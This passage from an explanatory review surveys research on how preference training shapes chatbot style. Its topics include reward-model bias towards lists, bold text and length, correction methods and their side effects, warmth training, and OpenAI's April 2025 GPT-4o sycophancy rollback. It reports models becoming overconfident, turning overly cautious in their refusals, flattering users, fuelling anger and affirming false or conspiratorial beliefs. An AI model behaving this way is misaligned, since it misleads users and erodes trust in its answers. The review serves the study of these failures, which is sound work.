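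To personalise predictions, the researchers first estimated the average weight from annotators who had rated few conversations. They then adjusted the weight for each frequent annotator using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations, and tested the adjusted weight on the rest. Personalising only the preference for paragraphs or lists improved the accuracy measure by up to 1.1%, reached with 16 conversations. With fewer conversations, choosing ones whose answers differed strongly on this feature helped.

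A gain of this size is modest, partly because a few conversations reveal little about a person. If 18% of annotators have a positive weight on paragraphs and the standard deviation is 0.42, the average weight must be about −0.38. Suppose one user's own choices suggest a weight of +0.50. The best estimate combines the two:

> estimate = average + share × (user's own value − average)
>
> share = 0.42² / (0.42² + standard error²)

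If four conversations give a standard error of 0.6, the share is 0.33 and the estimate is −0.09, so the chatbot would still lean slightly towards lists. Sixteen conversations would halve the standard error to 0.3, raising the share to 0.66 and the estimate to +0.20, which favours paragraphs. These standard errors are invented. A chatbot that adapts after one or two conversations is therefore mostly guessing from other people's taste, unless the user states a preference.

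Movva and colleagues chose a layout feature partly because it is safe to personalise. A model that adapts to every preference might also learn a user's political opinions and repeat them, creating an echo chamber. With separate named features, a developer can personalise the use of paragraphs and lists while keeping the weights on values the same for everyone. However, a method free to use all the differences between users would probably predict their choices more accurately.

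Tests of personalisation can also check whether reward models keep a user's values separate from style preferences such as verbosity. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether they can follow both. In some of its pairs, both answers are wordy and the correct choice depends on the user's values.

*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chatbots can work out a person's style during conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet plays 50 users with detailed personalities and preferences, including how formal and how long they like answers to be. Each user has ten sessions of five exchanges with the chatbot and scores every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The chatbot sees only the conversation. The best of the five models tested, GPT-5, averaged 3.94. It matched users' formality well (4.04) but did worse on length (3.49), where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.95. The researchers read GPT-5's replies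 and found that it often gave long, thorough answers to users who wanted short ones.

None of the five models, all from 2025, improved much over the ten sessions. Their scores usually rose during the first three sessions, then fell as the conversations became longer and more difficult. Having the model keep a written summary of the user's preferences, updated after every exchange, raised GPT-5's average to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, but did not help the others. Qwen3 recalled more facts about the user than DeepSeek R1, and did so more accurately, but its replies scored lower.

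A language model assigned these scores by estimating what a person would like. The researchers read conversations for only five of the 50 profiles to check that the scores seemed reasonable, and no real users rated their own conversations.

Using such a score as a training reward could also encourage pandering. The seven qualities include matching the user's emotions and sense of humour, but not giving correct advice. Suppose a user is furious with a friend and wants help writing a harsh message. A reply that shares the anger may score well on emotional fit even if the user would be better off waiting a day. Adapting the reply's length is less risky, as long as the shorter version keeps any warning the user needs.

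Asking users for their preferences, as ChatGPT does with its style settings, avoids having to infer them from a few conversations. It also lets users see and correct what the chatbot assumes about them, but it captures only the preferences they can recognise and describe.

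## Experiments on optimising style and removing it from the reward

Even when users can state their preferences, training still determines a chatbot's default style. Controlled experiments show that a few hundred comparisons can shift the preferences behind that default. Removing a style preference from the reward is harder and can change other parts of the chatbot's behaviour.

### A few hundred added pairs

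Zhang and colleagues gave reward models a preference for lists or bold text on purpose. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained the pattern. They then added matched pairs in which the answer with the pattern always counted as better. Finally, they gave each reward model the matched-pair test described earlier:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose the list | Chose the bold text |
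|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, produced most of the shift towards lists.

Such a small number of pairs can have a strong effect because the reward model can predict their labels only by giving weight to the pattern. The deletions also left no pairs that contradicted the added ones. In ordinary data, some rejected answers contain lists too, so the same number of pairs would probably have a weaker effect.

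The researchers then used four reward models, three of them biased in this way, to train Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO. Llama already formatted many of its answers, and all four reward models made it use more lists and bold text. The fourth was the baseline, whose preference data contained neither pattern. Its effect on lists was unexpected because it had shown almost no preference for them in the matched pairs. The paper doesn't identify the cause. Perhaps the answers with lists were also more detailed, and the baseline ranked them first for that reason.

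A second experiment began with a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only and hardly ever used bold text. This time the reward model had learned from added pairs for both patterns:

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-corrected AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
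| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

In the three-round version, the model writes new answers for each round, and the model from the previous round becomes the reference model. After the first round, on 20,000 prompts, the model formatted its answers about as often as the one-round model did after 60,000 prompts. The extra formatting in the three-round version therefore came mainly from repeating the process, which fits the theory that formatting keeps increasing when the reference model changes.

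The AlpacaEval scores also rose, but the test corrects only for length. Its judge, GPT-4, gives higher scores to responses with lists and bold text, so some of the improvement may come from formatting.

Ordinary preference data can have effects just as large. Other groups had trained two models from the same starting point, using reward models fitted to larger datasets with no added pairs. One model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

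Best-of-N sampling had a milder effect. With the reward model biased towards both lists and bold text, the share of answers with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4% as N grew, and the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%. If the reward model had always scored answers with lists above those without, and lists had occurred independently across answers to the same prompt, more than 80% of the selected answers would have had lists at N = 2. Either content often affected the scores more than lists did, or many prompts had lists in nearly all of their answers or in almost none.

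Researchers had already seen length grow in this way. Lamparth and colleagues trace much of the evidence to a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, *A Long Way to Go*. It found that longer answers were over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, and that training on these preferences made models write longer answers, which could raise their benchmark scores. Singhal and colleagues also tried subtracting a fixed penalty for length, which later researchers have tested in several forms.

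### Correcting the data

The simplest remedy is to delete the pairs that could teach the preference. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing lists or bold text, the reward model chose lists in 52.5% of matched pairs instead of 92.5%, and bold text in 49.0% instead of 89.0%. But this removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 98.3% to 92.2% on ordinary chat and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. The DPO result with the baseline reward model shows that a chatbot can still learn to format more after such a deletion.

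Developers can instead add training pairs in which the rejected answer is the one with the style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for the five features it had tested on people. The researchers selected training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and kept the preferred answer unchanged. They also mixed in some ordinary Arena comparisons so the new data would not differ too much from the old.

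After this training, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. Their RewardBench scores hardly changed. The change in disagreement varied widely by feature. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

The two increases occurred because the added pairs only ever penalise a feature, and the reward models already favoured structure about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often. A developer needs to know how often people prefer a feature before deciding whether to penalise it. The added pairs also aren't true matched pairs, because the losing answer started out as the worse one. A reward model can rank some of them correctly from their content and learn little about style.

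### Correcting the objective or the reward model

In 2024, Ryan Park and colleagues added a length term to the score that DPO fits to people's choices:

> score = β × ln(new probability / reference probability) + α × length

If the preferred answer is longer, the length term already explains part of the choice, so training raises that answer's probability less. At the optimum, the model behaves as if it had been trained on a reward of r − α × length.

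The answers did become shorter. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that in the published results, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in the reward implied by DPO in 11 of 12 settings with the penalty, when measured on answers the trained models wrote. The implied reward in ordinary DPO similarly correlates only weakly with length on the training data but much more strongly on the model's own answers.

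ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to layout:

> r = r_quality + r_format

The sum has to predict people's choices, as in an ordinary reward model. Training also minimises a second term:

> |correlation of r_quality with the pattern count| − correlation of r_format with the pattern count

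This pushes the quality score towards having no correlation with, say, the number of list items, and moves the correlation into the format score. The developer then keeps only the quality score. (One sentence in the paper names the format score here, but the definitions imply the quality score.)

Fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold text, so many training batches had none. This made the correlation unstable, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. Zhang and colleagues solved this by grouping the pairs that contained the pattern and skipping the second term in batches without it. With both patterns corrected, the reward model chose bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0%, and its accuracy stayed close to the original or improved.

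This worked much better than deletion, but the researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model. Corrections also risk removing too much. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which separate outputs for length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators had good reason to prefer the longer answer.

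*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, April 2026) presents a method for correcting a trained reward model's style bias without retraining it. The researchers ran the model on 500 examples and correlated the activation of each neuron, a small computing unit inside the model, with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the wording of the question. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method replaces those neurons' activations with their median values, so these activations no longer vary with the answer's length, formatting or other features.

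They compared this with a fixed length penalty and with a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. These are the results for a reward model called FsfairX, including those for a Llama 3 8B chatbot trained on its rankings:

| Correction | Accuracy when the better answer has more style | Accuracy when it has less | Chatbot's win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Chatbot's answer length |
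|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 46.9% | 44.0% | 79% |
| Subtracting the length curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 47.1% | 43.1% | 81% |
| Changing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 39.5% | 99% |

Both length corrections helped when the better answer was plainer and hurt when it was more styled. Changing neurons avoided this trade-off, but mainly because it changed so little. It altered only about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons and made the reward model no better at recognising a good plain answer.

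In a smaller reward model, GRM, the method altered about 21,000 neurons and did slightly better. Accuracy on good plain answers rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, and the chatbot's length-corrected win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty raised these figures further, to 51.3% and 44.5%, but lowered the uncorrected win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. The uncorrected rate still includes any bias the AI judge has towards long answers, so which method looks better depends partly on the measure.

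### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Most of these tests ask whether a reward model still favours the feature that the correction targeted. Lamparth and colleagues asked what else changes when a chatbot trains on the corrected reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using a public reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback, and subtracted a penalty for length:

> reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

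The researchers tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open questions from TriviaQA. For each open question, the model gave an answer and the probability that it was right, and an AI judge checked the answer.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
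| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance of being more confident in a right answer than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the model wrong more often on open-ended questions and less able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without a penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty must be responsible. Checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would not have revealed either problem.

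The researchers call this reward bias substitution. In their explanation, the reward model scores confident answers higher than hedged ones. With a length penalty, leaving out a hedge raises the reward both by making the answer sound more confident and by shortening it. Since the chatbot can no longer raise its reward by adding words, training makes it sound more certain instead.

The fall in accuracy is better established than this explanation. At λ = 8, the model's overconfidence (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the trained model relied more on confidence to earn reward.

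The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. The 95% interval at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the decline at λ = 4 could be chance. The experiment used one small chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts. Another group tested a similar penalty with three other models and found a different side effect, overly cautious refusals, but gave only examples as evidence.

### Six possible outcomes

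To classify the effects of a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two chatbots, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They ask whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any spurious feature changed other than the one the correction targeted. (A spurious feature, as defined earlier, adds nothing to quality once the other features are known.)

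| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution, using accuracy on open questions as a proxy for true quality and treating confidence as the other spurious feature.

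Contaminated success is easy to overlook because the answers are better. Suppose a developer penalises lists and the chatbot starts putting a bold label on every paragraph instead. The answers may improve overall, but the chatbot has replaced one formatting habit with another.

Overcorrection may occur because the penalty is too strong or because the feature carried useful information, as numbered steps do in a recipe. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying the correction at several fractions of its full strength. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no weaker version does, the correction probably removed useful information.

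The outcome can also depend on the data used to design the correction. People and AI judges associate length with other qualities in different ways, so a penalty may work when fitted to one group's choices but fail when fitted to the other's.

### Why a fixed dataset can't identify the outcome

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed dataset of answers, but training depends on the answers the chatbot itself writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the fixed dataset can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the dataset includes the true quality of every answer.

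The proof uses an example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The original reward adds up all three:

> original reward = length + confidence + quality
>
> corrected reward = confidence + quality

In the fixed dataset, the three features are uncorrelated. The dataset and both rewards then stay the same while the reference model changes. If we measure each feature in standard deviations, the formula for the optimum gives the effect of the correction:

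> change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β
>
> change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

These are the correlations in the reference model's own answers. A reward for length also raises whatever accompanies length in those answers, and removing the reward takes that increase away. With β = 1, four reference models give four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
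|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any test on the fixed dataset gives the same result in all four rows, because nothing in the dataset has changed. (Confidence falls in the middle two rows, but the taxonomy counts a change in either direction. With a negative correlation it would rise.)

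Tests that only check which answer scores higher also miss changes in reward scale, which affect training the same way as changes in β.

The proof assumes that each conversation has a single reply, that training reaches its optimum and that rewards are bounded. The features must also be distinct and able to vary separately, which is only roughly true of real text. Most importantly, the fixed dataset must differ from what the reference model writes. If a developer uses the reference model's own answers and knows β, they can estimate the outcome without any training by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training would favour answers that the reference model rarely gives.

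The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues discuss, researchers trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and optimised chatbots against them. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. A fixed test can therefore help predict how well a reward model will work, even though it can't prove that a correction removed a bias.

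The researchers also prove that measuring the answers of both trained chatbots is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the taxonomy, which defines the outcomes by those measurements. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and decide which features are spurious.

### What published remedies have shown

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' method of subtracting the length curve. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best one, with and without the correction. Across the pooled AlpacaEval answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction seemed to work.

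However, best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One reward model went from slightly favouring longer answers (0.088) to favouring shorter ones more strongly (−0.228). Length-corrected win rates improved for two reward models, worsened for two and stayed level for the fifth. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of one reward model's picks that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

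The within-prompt correlations would have revealed this failure before any answers were selected, because the researchers calculated them from the candidate answers. They couldn't have shown what happened to confidence or flattery. Another method worked better. It removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation, which brought the within-prompt correlations closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the win rate for four.

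Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. They found that none reported enough to establish a successful mitigation by their definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests. Another twelve found that the optimised model's quality improved, but didn't report the effect on a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on the optimised model's quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the optimised model's answers.

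Many of the 30 remedies may have worked, and a developer could reasonably accept a small change in another feature in return for better answers. But we can't determine from the published results which remedies left other features unchanged.

Developers should first test the corrected reward in a short training run or in best-of-N sampling, using at least two reference models of different origins, because the same correction can help one and harm another. They should report how length, confidence and flattery change along with correctness, and judge quality by a standard separate from the reward. They should also report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, so that others can see whether the correction changed the strength of training. Even after these checks, they should limit their claims to the features they measured.

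For a developer who wants fewer lists, this means also counting headings and bold labels in the new chatbot's answers, and checking that justified hedges and correct facts are still there. Such checks are easy to leave out. Zhang and colleagues, for example, corrected a reward model for bold text alone and didn't report whether its preference for lists had changed.

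## Experiments on training for warmth

Tone raises the same concern as length, because training a chatbot to be friendlier could unintentionally change how often its answers are right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and found that all of them made more mistakes. (Sycophancy here means affirming what a user believes, whether or not it is true.) A later study suggests that some of the loss in accuracy, at least in small models, comes from the extra training and not from the warmth.

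### Five warmer models

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intentions. To make warm training data, they started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused, which left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend, with instructions to keep the facts. The instructions, which appear in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also ruled out emojis, new formatting and much extra length, so tone should have been the main difference. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals.

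They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the warm answers. They tracked warmth with SocioT Warmth, a score of how much more probability a small language model assigns to a text after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models at that point. Human raters also found these models' answers warmer.

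The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (125 questions from MASK, a test of honesty). The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, the average error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but none of these averages is that high.

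### Sadness and false beliefs

The researchers then added a sentence to each question that expressed an emotion, described the user's relationship with the chatbot or said how much was at stake. In some versions, the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
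|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the chatbot | 6.6 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference in particular | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Emotions in general made little difference. Sadness widened the gap considerably, while anger and happiness had no clear effect.

The gap also widened when users stated false beliefs, but more than half of the 11 points was already there when they stated no belief. The warm models' mistakes therefore can't all come from agreeing with the user. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of error. When a user said that Hitler had escaped to Argentina, a warm model replied that many people believe this and that declassified documents support the idea. When another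 user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, without stating a belief, the original model said yes, but the warm one said that opinions differ.

### What the controls exclude

After warmth training, the models scored about as well as before on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the damage.

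The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but this doesn't explain their additional errors either. After adjustment for length, their error rate was still 7.0 points higher.

For the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with answers in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the original models, and made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. For these three models, this largely rules out the possibility that training on these conversations would have done the same harm whatever the style of the answers.

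Comparing warm and cold models doesn't isolate warmth completely. Training on direct answers might itself improve accuracy, as it seems to have done for Llama 70B, so the comparison may overstate how much warmth reduces accuracy. GPT-4o's cold training also used a learning-rate setting of 0.1 instead of 0.25, because the higher setting made the training unstable. Most importantly, the researchers didn't train a model on the original answers with their tone unchanged.

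They also tried instructing models to be warm instead of training them. Errors again tended to rise, by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B when the user stated a false belief, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than with training.

### Training on the original answers

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing control. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original answers, one used warm rewrites, and one matched the tone to the request: direct for facts, firm for corrections, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. These are the averages over the three models:

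| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| MASK | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| Empathy in counselling answers (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training on the original answers did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between the training conversations, which often had many turns, and the single questions in the tests.

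Some differences between models don't show up in the averages. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each did 4 points worse than the versions trained on the original answers, while the warm DeepSeek-R1 did 9 points better.

The two studies conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues tested only small models, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' cold controls had at least 32 billion parameters. Small models may lose more from any extra training, as Llama 8B's MMLU result also suggests. Shi and colleagues also trained on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and at twice the learning rate Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. That could have caused enough general damage to hide a smaller effect of warmth.

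The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, so a model could not give a vague answer, as the warm model did about the moon landings. To measure agreement with users, they used opinion questions on which the untrained models already took the user's side about 95% of the time, so training for warmth could hardly have increased it.

Their next experiment used 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, some of them from the same datasets. Warm training on these examples did little harm to general knowledge or mathematics. But the warm models' honesty scores on MASK fell in all three cases, from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek-R1. With matched tone, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%. Warmth therefore seems to reduce honesty even when the training examples are closer to the tests. However, the experiment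 had no version with unaltered tone, and MASK scores can change for other reasons. In the earlier experiment, Qwen3's score doubled after training on ChatGPT's original answers.

Shi and colleagues also tested how emotion affects accuracy, by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to factual questions. Medical reasoning suffered most, and the untrained Llama lost more accuracy (from 43% to 29%) than the warm one (from 53% to 49%). The untrained model sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that sadness widens the gap may therefore not hold for models trained on medical questions and counselling conversations, as the warm models here were.

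Another criticism is that the warmth score, SocioT Warmth, matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with about 80% for a Gemini model. But empathy isn't the same as warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues had also checked their models' warmth with human raters. The criticism casts more doubt on how much warmer the models became than on the finding that they made more errors.

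### Softened content

GPT-4o's rewriting may have changed more than the tone of the warm training answers, and the researchers checked only a small sample. If it turned some firm statements into gentle ones, the models learned to be vague from those examples.

The cold control suggests that lost facts are unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any fact lost in the warm rewriting would usually be missing from the cold answers too. Yet the cold models stayed accurate. The control doesn't rule out softening as a cause, because removing reassurance could also have restored plain statements that the warm version had softened.

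A partial replication on the forum LessWrong, *emergent sycophancy*, included a version that avoids the problem. The researcher trained one model on 2,500 ordinary answers, plus some refusals, and others on altered versions of the same data. Two of these versions made the answers warmer or colder, one only added a compliment to the start of each answer, and one only added emojis. The models then talked with a simulated user who became increasingly delusional over ten exchanges. The warm model went along with the delusions more than the ordinary model did, and the cold model went along less. The model trained on compliments went along slightly more than the ordinary one, and the effect of emojis was within the margin of error.

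The result for compliments suggests that friendliness can cause some agreement even when the content of the training answers stays the same. But the test used only nine scripts, each run 15 times, and the researcher found many of the models' replies more similar than different. Instructing a model to open with a compliment had a stronger effect than the training. An instruction can influence the whole answer, whereas the training examples only added a compliment before an unchanged answer.

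The researcher had trouble reproducing the result for false beliefs. When the user stated a wrong answer, about as many of the model's answers improved as got worse. The grading on TruthfulQA also seemed doubtful. For example, if a model answered that people associate opening an umbrella indoors with bad luck, the grader could mark it wrong because the reference answer was that you might knock something over. The researcher didn't have the original code or data, so the replication itself may have been flawed.

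### Warmth and agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that warmth and accommodation occur together in human writing. People soften bad news and tell white lies to protect a relationship, so a model that learns to write like a close friend may also learn to avoid contradicting users. People who compare answers may have strengthened the link by rewarding warmth over correctness.

Other work supports a link between warmth and agreement, but not this explanation for it. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 13 models played characters with different personalities. In nine of them, more agreeable characters also affirmed users' views more often, with a correlation of up to 0.87. One of the others, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the opposite pattern (−0.48). The link is partly built into the test, because psychologists count reluctance to argue as part of agreeableness.

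*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy inside a model. The method finds a direction in the model's activations for each trait, then shifts the activations along it while the model writes. The directions for warmth and sycophancy overlapped. With the overlap removed, reducing sycophancy still made the answers less warm. The measure of warmth may count some agreement as warmth, in which case no method could fully separate the two.

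Models can learn to resist users even from warm training examples. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) paired hostile or sceptical users with warm, calming replies. Four models trained on these examples refused harmful requests more often than before and scored higher on warmth.

Instructions can also limit where warmth applies. In Shi and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o mini, an instruction to be warm in every answer lowered its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%, though part of that drop may reflect wording, since the test required an exact match. An instruction to be warm about personal troubles and direct about facts gave a score of 75%. Neither instruction reduced agreement much, and the model still sided with the user on more than 90% of the opinion questions.

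### Warmth as one reward among many

In all these fine-tuning experiments, the model learned only to imitate the examples, and nothing in the objective checked whether a new answer was right. Commercial developers also train on human preferences and on rewards for correct answers. Voters' liking for a positive tone probably adds some reward for warmth, but it competes with the others:

> reward = a × warmth + b × accuracy + other terms

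A warm answer that corrects the user scores well on the first two terms. For example, a reply to someone who is feeling low and thinks the Earth is flat can offer both sympathy and a correction. By the earlier reasoning about length, a reward for warmth lowers accuracy only if the reference model's warmer answers tend to be less accurate, and a strong enough reward for accuracy could offset this.

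In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters mainly for empathy, with smaller rewards for length and general quality. An AI judge scored quality, including accuracy, but didn't check answers against a reference. The empathy score for counselling answers rose from 3.59 to 3.92. The general knowledge score fell from 35% to 29%, while scores on mathematics and TruthfulQA stayed level. Honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%, a difference of about eight answers that could be due to chance. The researchers trained the model only once and had no comparison run without the empathy reward, so they can't tell whether that reward caused the losses.

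Ibrahim and colleagues accept that companies' more elaborate training may balance warmth and accuracy better than theirs did. Testing this would require training the same model with and without a reward for warmth, keeping the reward for accuracy fixed, and comparing the two versions' free-text answers to users who are sad or mistaken.

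## Reports from deployed chatbots

Companies seldom publish controlled comparisons of this kind for their commercial chatbots, but they have sometimes explained why a chatbot's style changed. These explanations can describe effects that appeared only once millions of people were using the model. Outsiders can rarely check them, however, because they can't repeat the training.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

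On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, partly to improve the model's default personality. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

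An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.3 lower for a flattering answer than for a plain one, and the new reward is 0.4 higher. With β at 0.1, training on the main reward alone multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−3), or about 0.05. If the developer adds the new reward to the unchanged main reward, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher overall, and training multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

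OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model mostly gave good results, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The measures in A/B tests include thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. But training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, so a good thumbs rating was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

The warning came from staff who try out each model before release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it, even though the reward included the preference in users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

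By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and treat personality problems as a reason to delay a release.

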